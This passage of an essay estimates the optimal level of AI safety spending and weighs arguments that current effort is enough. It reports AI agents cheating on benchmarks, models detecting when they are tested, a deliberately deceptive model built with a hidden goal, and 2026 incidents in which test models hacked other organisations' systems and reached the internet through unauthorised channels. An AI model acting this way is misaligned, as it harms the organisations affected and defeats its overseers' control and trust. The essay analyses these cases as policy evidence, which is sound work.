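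Monitoring found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using benchmark data, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. They could do this because there were clear rules and a score to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns research without such a score, where people have to judge whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. Automated research of this kind could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A developer might then release a dangerous model because it was confident the model was safe. The safety work would then have increased the risk, a possibility that curves of Jones's type don't allow for.

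Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier experiment, asks whether alignment research can keep up as models help to build their successors. The August study gives some reason for hope about failures that people can already measure. For the planner's rule, it shows that one kind of safety research has become much cheaper, but not how much that research is worth.

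### A gap worked out in the open

The following calculation at least uses the same time span, ten years, for both the cost and the benefit. It covers the United States and takes most of its values from Jones.

With $7.5 million for each of 340 million lives, and a small discount for the ten-year wait, extinction would cost Americans about $2,300 trillion. If the risk is 1% and money can remove half of it, the most that spending can save is $11.5 trillion. Call this R, and let H be the cost of halving the removable risk. The first dollar then saves 0.69 × R/H dollars (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If that is more than one dollar, the best total to spend over ten years is

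(H ÷ 0.69) × ln(0.69 × R/H)

and otherwise it is zero.

Suppose that H is $1 trillion. The first dollar saves about $8, and the best total is $3 trillion, or $300 billion a year. This is the middle case below, and it happens to be close to Jones's 1% of GDP. If halving the risk costs $10 trillion instead, the first dollar saves only 80 cents and the optimum is zero. If it costs $10 trillion and the risk is 10%, the optimum is $3 trillion a year. (That falls to about $2.7 trillion if one allows for people missing each further dollar more as they give up a tenth of their income.)

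For actual effort there are at least three candidates:

- **$0.1 billion a year** is Impatient_Longtermist's figure.
- **$0.8 billion** adds Anthropic's safety compute.
- **$5 billion** is a broad figure and mostly guesswork. It assumes that four leading companies each spend as much as Anthropic on safety compute, that their 373 safety staff cost $1 million each, and that two companies each lose $0.75 billion a year by delaying models.

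| Actual effort per year | Optimum of zero | Optimum of $300 billion | Optimum of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion too much | $299.9 billion short (3,000 times) | $2,999.9 billion short (30,000 times) |
| $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion too much | $299.2 billion short (375 times) | $2,999.2 billion short (3,750 times) |
| $5 billion | $5 billion too much | $295 billion short (60 times) | $2,995 billion short (600 times) |

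In the middle column, the ratio falls from 3,000 to 60 as the definition of actual effort widens, but the gap in dollars shrinks by less than 2%. The ratio therefore mostly reflects a choice about what to count as safety effort, while the gap in dollars depends almost entirely on the optimum.

### Risk or effectiveness?

The next table varies both inputs tenfold in each direction from the middle case. It gives the optimal spending per year.

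| Cost of halving the removable risk | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $63 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $300 billion | $630 billion |
| $10 trillion | $0 | $0 | $3 trillion |

The risk and the effectiveness of spending matter equally in deciding whether to spend anything, because the return on the first dollar depends only on the risk divided by the cost of halving it. Starting from the middle values, a tenfold fall in either one reduces optimal spending to zero.

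Where spending is worthwhile, effectiveness usually affects optimal spending more than risk does. From the middle case, a tenfold rise in risk about doubles the optimum, while a tenfold rise in effectiveness cuts it to around a fifth. A hundredfold change in risk changes the optimum by only a factor of three in the top row, compared with a factor of thirty for a hundredfold change in effectiveness in the right-hand column.

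Effectiveness is also the more uncertain of the two. The risk estimates above run from about 0.04% to 10%, a factor of 250. Jones assumes that halving the removable risk costs a full year's GDP, or $31 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's package, which removes about 5% of the total risk for $400 billion, implies a cost of about $2.6 trillion. Gan's equations, with the invented compute budget of $100 billion, imply about $5 billion. The highest of these costs is more than 6,000 times the lowest.

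If Gan's figure were right and the risk were 1%, the optimum would be only $5.3 billion a year, hardly more than the broad estimate of current effort. Safety would be cheap enough that the shortfall would nearly vanish, provided that the delays and staff counted in that estimate worked as well as Gan's safety compute. The gap in dollars can therefore be small either because safety research is very effective or because it is useless.

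### Large ratios and modest returns

As in the invented example, the next dollar may achieve little even if the gap is large. The table below shows how much harm the next dollar would prevent if actual effort stayed at $0.8 billion a year for ten years.

| Risk | Cost of halving the removable risk | Optimum per year | Optimum ÷ actual effort | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $5.3 billion | 7 | About $530 |
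| 1% | $1 trillion | $300 billion | 375 | $8 |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $3 trillion | 3,750 | $8 |

Extra money is worth most in the top row, where the ratio is smallest. A few billion dollars there would remove most of the risk that money can remove, and further spending would achieve little. In the bottom row, each billion barely changes the risk, so the return starts low and falls very slowly as spending grows. The planner spends $30 trillion over the ten years before the return on an extra dollar falls from $8 to $1.

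An $8 return is still very good for a government. But a charity would be badly mistaken to read "3,750 times underfunded" as a sign that its next grant would do thousands of times more good than usual.

### How fast the money could grow

All these optima wrongly assume that money buys safety at the same rate however quickly it arrives. The 59 people in the February survey had attended a meeting whose organisers reported broad agreement that a lack of skilled people holds the field back more than a lack of money. Only 15% of them named technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. The group was small and like-minded, but the result is notable given that their median estimate of the danger was 25%.

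A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Assuming a researcher and the necessary chips cost $1 million a year, $300 billion would pay for 300,000 researchers. About 1,500 people now work in the field, including the safety teams at the largest companies. Even if that number doubled every year, it would take between seven and eight years to reach 300,000.

AI agents could absorb money much faster. At $4 an hour, $300 billion would keep more than eight million of them running day and night, if there were enough chips. But Chen and colleagues still see people choosing or building the benchmarks and then refining the methods the agents find. With a few thousand people to do that, most of the eight million agents would produce work nobody had time to check.

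A company can, however, delay a model without hiring anyone, so the part of the optimum that consists of output lost to delay could grow almost at once.

Suppose the field can use at most twice as much research funding each year as the year before, and any excess is wasted. Starting from $5 billion, useful spending would be $10 billion next year, then $20 billion, $40 billion, $80 billion and $160 billion, and would reach $300 billion in the sixth year. Even though the initial gap of $295 billion is real, a government that spent $300 billion a year from the start would waste about $1.2 trillion in the first five years and end up no safer than if it had doubled its spending each year.

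In the middle case, the gradual path removes 72% of the removable risk over ten years, compared with 88% if all the money had been useful immediately. If the danger came after five years, the gradual path would by then have removed only 19%. The sooner the danger might come, the more it is worth paying to train people and build tests early, before there is $300 billion of useful work to do.

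## The case that safety effort is already near or above the optimum

In the middle case of the calculation above, the best level of safety effort for the United States is $300 billion a year, while a generous count of actual effort comes to $5 billion. People who think present effort is about right, or already too high, would change at least one input. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others held fixed, to close the gap.

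| Argument | Input it changes | Value used so far | Value that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is small | Risk over ten years | 1% | 0.13% |
| Markets already reward safety | Developer's share of the loss | 0.09% | 100% |
| Counts miss most safety work | Actual effort per year | $5 billion | $300 billion |
| The work is premature | Cost of halving the removable risk | $1 trillion | $8 trillion |
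| Safety work speeds up AI | Extra expected loss per dollar spent | $0 | $6.70 |
| The money has better uses | Value given up per dollar spent | $1 | $7.70 |
| Waiting is costly | Cost of a week's delay | $15 billion | $61 billion, if six weeks is to be enough |

The developer's share is for a company worth $2 trillion, and the last row uses the invented example of testing a model before release.

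In the middle case, the next dollar spent on safety saves about $8, but nobody knows the risk, the effectiveness of safety work or its cost to society to within a factor of two. If the risk were half as large, the work half as effective and the cost twice as high, the next dollar would save only $1 and the gap would vanish.

### A danger that is small or far away

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word, can't lead to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no system that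 can dominate people will suddenly appear. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports this argument and quotes his claim that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

Growiec and Prettner list LeCun's probability of doom as below 0.01%. At 0.01%, the first dollar spent on safety in the middle case saves eight cents, so Jones's condition for spending nothing is met. Even if halving the removable risk cost only $5 billion, as Gan's equations imply, the optimum would be $2 billion a year, which is less than the generous count of present effort.

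But a planner can't just adopt LeCun's number when many other experts give much higher ones. Suppose the planner puts 97% weight on his 0.01% and 3% weight on a ten-year risk of 5%. The average is 0.16%, still above the 0.13% at which the gap closes. The gap closes only if the planner is almost 98% sure that LeCun is right.

The comparison with jets also assumes a lot of safety effort, since manufacturers and regulators work hard to keep flying safe. If 0.01% is the risk after developers adopt good standards, the risk without those standards, which the calculation needs, could be much higher. LeCun also told his Seoul audience that today's AI only reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, but that exception is large when the worry is AI that breaks into computers.

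Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to adapt. They expect AI to take similarly long and people to stay in control of it. They argue that a system has to work reliably in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail at that earlier stage, and its makers would redesign it. They see deception by AI models as an engineering problem, and say developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI.

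One of their own examples shows how a system can pass its tests and still fail. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. AI models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, which Anthropic told investors significantly limits its ability to assess safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

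Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements.

This gives the planner a reason to pay for better measurements. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the true risk is 10%, and otherwise it is zero. The average is 1%, so a planner who can't find out which is true spends $300 billion a year. A planner who could find out first would spend $630 billion a year if the risk were 10% and nothing if it were zero, and would be about $3.7 trillion better off on average over the ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and most definitions of safety effort include that kind of research.

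Kapoor and Narayanan also describe what they consider the median outcome, but most of the expected loss comes from much worse outcomes. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic danger. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use a new tool without waiting decades for the economy to adopt it.

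A more distant danger does not, by itself, lower the optimal total spending on safety by much. If the danger is thirty years away instead of ten, a 1% discount rate lowers the loss by 18%, and the optimal total falls from $3 trillion to $2.7 trillion. Spread over thirty years, that is still $90 billion a year.

### What customers, investors and courts reward

Self-driving cars are the best example of a market that rewards safety. Waymo, the most cautious of the companies that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, is also the most successful. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes.

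Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own industry in its prospectus. Wang and Soni report that it believes "the market will reward" safe AI systems, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that failing to manage safety could hurt its brand and business. Investors also have reason to care about safety, because misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing, as the analyst Trevor Noren points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

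The same prospectus lists reasons why the reward may be too small. More testing can delay a release and so harm Anthropic's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that a serious incident at any laboratory could damage the whole industry's reputation. If that damage fell equally on four companies, the company that caused the incident would bear only a quarter of it.

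In the car example, regulators also punished Cruise by revoking its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where the market failed, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular company's product. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 were hard to trace too. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the FBI without knowing who had done it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked about it (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), so customers couldn't punish Google for it before then.

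It is also unclear whether customers punish broken promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it had a model that reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. Its revenue still grew twelvefold in 2025. The change may have made no difference to safety, but it evidently didn't drive many customers away.

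Liability works better when the victims are alive and easy to identify. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly copied illegally. A lawyer quoted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* put the settlement at less than 1% of the company's value, although a trial could have led to damages in the trillions. Insurance could encourage care before an accident, because insurers can charge careless companies more. But OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

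None of these incentives grows with the size of the harm once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Extinction would cost Americans about $2,300 trillion on the figures used above, so a company worth $2 trillion would bear 0.09% of the loss. In the middle case, the company would have to bear an eighth of the loss before its first dollar of safety spending paid off, and 81% of the loss before it chose to spend even $270 billion a year.

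A defender of markets can reply that customers pay for protection against small accidents, and that the same protection makes large ones less likely. For example, a secure test environment can contain both an error-prone model and a dangerous one. This is probably true, but it can't supply enough safety in the middle case, where the gap is $295 billion a year, or about nine times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its rate for the first half of 2026.

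### Safety work under other names

According to Semafor, technology companies argue that safety is part of their ordinary work, so counts of safety staff or papers miss it. This argument has some merit, because training that stops chatbots from producing harmful answers has been essential to selling them, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe. A product team may do that work without calling it safety.

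The gap would close only if actual effort were sixty times the generous count. If four companies each spent as much on compute as Anthropic did in early 2026, and all of that spending counted as safety effort, the total would be $72 billion a year, about a quarter of what is needed.

Safety effort could be near or above the optimum if it were defined much more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against AI misuse lie outside the companies that build AI. For instance, they recommend spam filters, safer browsers and staff training to counter fraudulent emails. The world's total spending on computer security, disease control and other such defences is very large.

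But the risk estimates already take those defences into account. A forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% is assuming a world with spam filters and hospitals. In the middle case, the benefit of the next dollar depends only on how much removable risk is left and how much it costs to halve it. If $295 billion a year of ordinary engineering is already holding the risk down to 1%, the next dollar still saves $8, whether or not that engineering is counted as safety work.

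### Work done too early

Research on AI that doesn't exist yet may solve the wrong problems. A review on Jotwell, a site that recommends legal scholarship, concludes from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that even if superintelligence becomes dangerous one day, anything people do now to prepare for it will have addressed the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor write that trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. Sceptics of AI risk could also ask, as Semafor does, how many papers on car safety anyone wrote before the Model T.

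This argument depends on a lower estimate of how effective present spending is. Safety effort no longer falls short of the optimum if halving the removable risk costs $8 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The $8 trillion figure is well within the range of published assumptions.

Early work that doesn't reduce risk can still be worthwhile, though, if the field needs time to grow. Suppose nothing done in the next five years lowers the risk, and useful spending can at most double each year, starting from $5 billion. If funders start expanding the field now, it can do $1.5 trillion of useful work in years six to ten, which removes 65% of the removable risk. If they wait five years, it can do only $310 billion of useful work in that period, which removes 19%. Starting early costs about $1.5 trillion more in total and prevents $5.2 trillion of expected losses. This assumes that people trained on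 today's problems will still be useful later. If their skills go out of date, the case for waiting is much stronger.

Another version of the argument is that researchers need capable models to study safety. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Anthropic as holding this view when it was still a small company. In 2023 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, was building a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, with a public goal of answering helpfully and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the secret goal. A weaker model might not be able to deceive anyone well enough for the test to be informative.

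His experiment also suggests a reply, since researchers can create a weak form of a future danger and study it before the full danger arrives. If better models make safety research more productive, a laboratory should do more of that research each time it builds one. The argument supports building capable models, but not neglecting safety once they exist.

### Side effects and better uses

Safety work can also speed up AI. The training that made chatbots less offensive helped companies sell them, and the sales paid for more powerful models. Some of the benefit of safety research may therefore come with added danger that the risk curves above leave out.

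A small rise in risk would be enough to close the gap. In the middle case, it would take an extra expected loss of $6.70 for every safety dollar. For a budget of $5 billion, that means adding about 0.0015 percentage points to the risk of extinction each year. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the argument is equally hard to refute and to confirm.

The concern that safety work advances capabilities applies to some safety work much more than to the rest. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but stopping it from leaving a test environment doesn't obviously make the next model more capable. A planner worried about advancing capabilities would move money towards the second kind of work and might still want to spend more on safety overall.

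Some people think the money could do more good elsewhere. According to Semafor, effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, believe that the focus on risk does more harm than good because it holds back progress. In the planner's rule, this means counting lost progress against safety effort, in addition to the money spent on it.

According to Anthropic's accounts, each dollar it spent on serving customers in early 2026 brought in about $6.80. If every dollar of safety effort displaced that much value, the optimum in the middle case would fall from $300 billion to $23 billion a year. That would still be five times present effort, down from sixty times.

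The $6.80 figure overstates the cost over longer periods, when companies can order more chips, and it doesn't apply to salaries. But the displaced services could be worth more than their revenue, because some customers get more value from AI than they pay for. For a quick increase in safety compute, opportunity cost may well be the best reason to think the optimum is much closer to present effort than it looks.

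### The price of waiting

KTVU reports that Amodei rejects a pause partly because of rivalry with authoritarian states and partly because of AI's great benefits. These are the two main drawbacks of delay, and models of optimal delay include both.

In the invented testing example, the planner waits 14 weeks because each week costs society $15 billion. Six weeks would be enough if each week cost $61 billion. At $10 million a life, the extra $46 billion is equivalent to 4,600 deaths. About 1.2 million people die worldwide every week, so if a week's delay to a new model kept medicine from saving half of 1% of them, six weeks would be too long. The planner would also stop after six weeks if rivals caused each week of waiting to raise the risk by about 0.056 percentage points, rather than the 0.01 assumed in the example.

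However, delaying one model by a week doesn't delay every cure by a week. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and it presumably delays medical benefits by a similar amount. Anyone who counts the full six weeks as a delay to cures should also count them as extra time for safety.

Rushing to deploy AI can delay its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries that is generally thought to have severely limited its use. If one bad accident had the same effect on AI, the benefits lost could far exceed those lost to a few months of testing.

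The argument about rivals depends on the assumption that the country with the most powerful AI wins the race. Researchers at RAND describe five races, one of which is to manage the risks of AI. A country that gets powerful AI first but suffers frequent accidents may benefit less than one that is slower and more careful. This is plausible for economic competition, but less reassuring if a lead of a few months would decide a war.

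### Enough effort in the wrong places

Narayanan comes close to calling present effort sufficient. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, he answers the question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

In a later essay, however, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have invested too little in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want experts to look for security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. These measures help no matter which company's model causes the harm, and they still help if somebody releases a similar model for free a few months later. By contrast, a developer can't train a model to refuse every harmful request, because many harmful tasks consist of harmless steps. A model that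 writes a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

This is a claim that effort is misdirected, and it doesn't imply that the total is high enough. Suppose the last dollar spent on training models to refuse requests saves $2, and the last dollar spent on hospital security saves $8. Moving money from the first to the second helps, but both dollars save more than they cost, so the planner would also increase the total. The current total could be high enough only if some of it saves less than a dollar per dollar spent, and even then the planner would expand the rest.

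Whether Narayanan and Kapoor support this case depends on how safety effort is defined. A reader could take them to be saying that there is already plenty of research on misalignment, but could also cite them in support of a large increase in safety effort if the term covers every defence against harm from AI.

### The 2026 breaches as evidence

Between May and September 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were found to have entered other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that in one of these cases, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information.

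LeCun blames the people who ran the tests. He told Forlini that the agents did what their developers had asked, that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Anthropic's account partly supports him. Mills reports that the company found no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by contrast, describes its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared systems to reach the internet. They were running with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour doesn't show how often a released model would do the same.

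LeCun's account is good evidence against a high risk of extinction but poor evidence that developers put enough effort into safety. Developers spent too little on prevention unless stopping the break-ins would have cost more than the expected harm. That is possible, because the actual damage was small, but LeCun doesn't claim it. OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks earlier, according to AInauten's *OpenAI staff observed warning signs before AI agent hacking crusade*, and the company conceded that it could have responded sooner.

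The breaches also partly support the view that effort is misdirected. In two of Google's three cases, the model found passwords in a public repository, and in the third it guessed them. Better password security would have kept out both the model and human criminals, while more research on the goals of AI models would have done little to protect those companies. The breaches at least show that ordinary security work belongs in a safety budget.

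How much the breaches should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what that person believed before. Someone who gave a 98% weight to LeCun's 0.01% and a 2% weight to a risk of 5% had an average estimate of 0.11%, low enough for present effort to be sufficient. If the breaches were twice as likely in a world where the risk is 5% as in one where LeCun is right (an invented ratio), the weight on the 5% risk rises to about 4% and the average to 0.21%. The optimum in the middle case rises from zero to about $70 billion a year. Someone who had given the 5% risk a weight of only 0.1% would end up with an average of 0.02% and would still see no reason to spend more.
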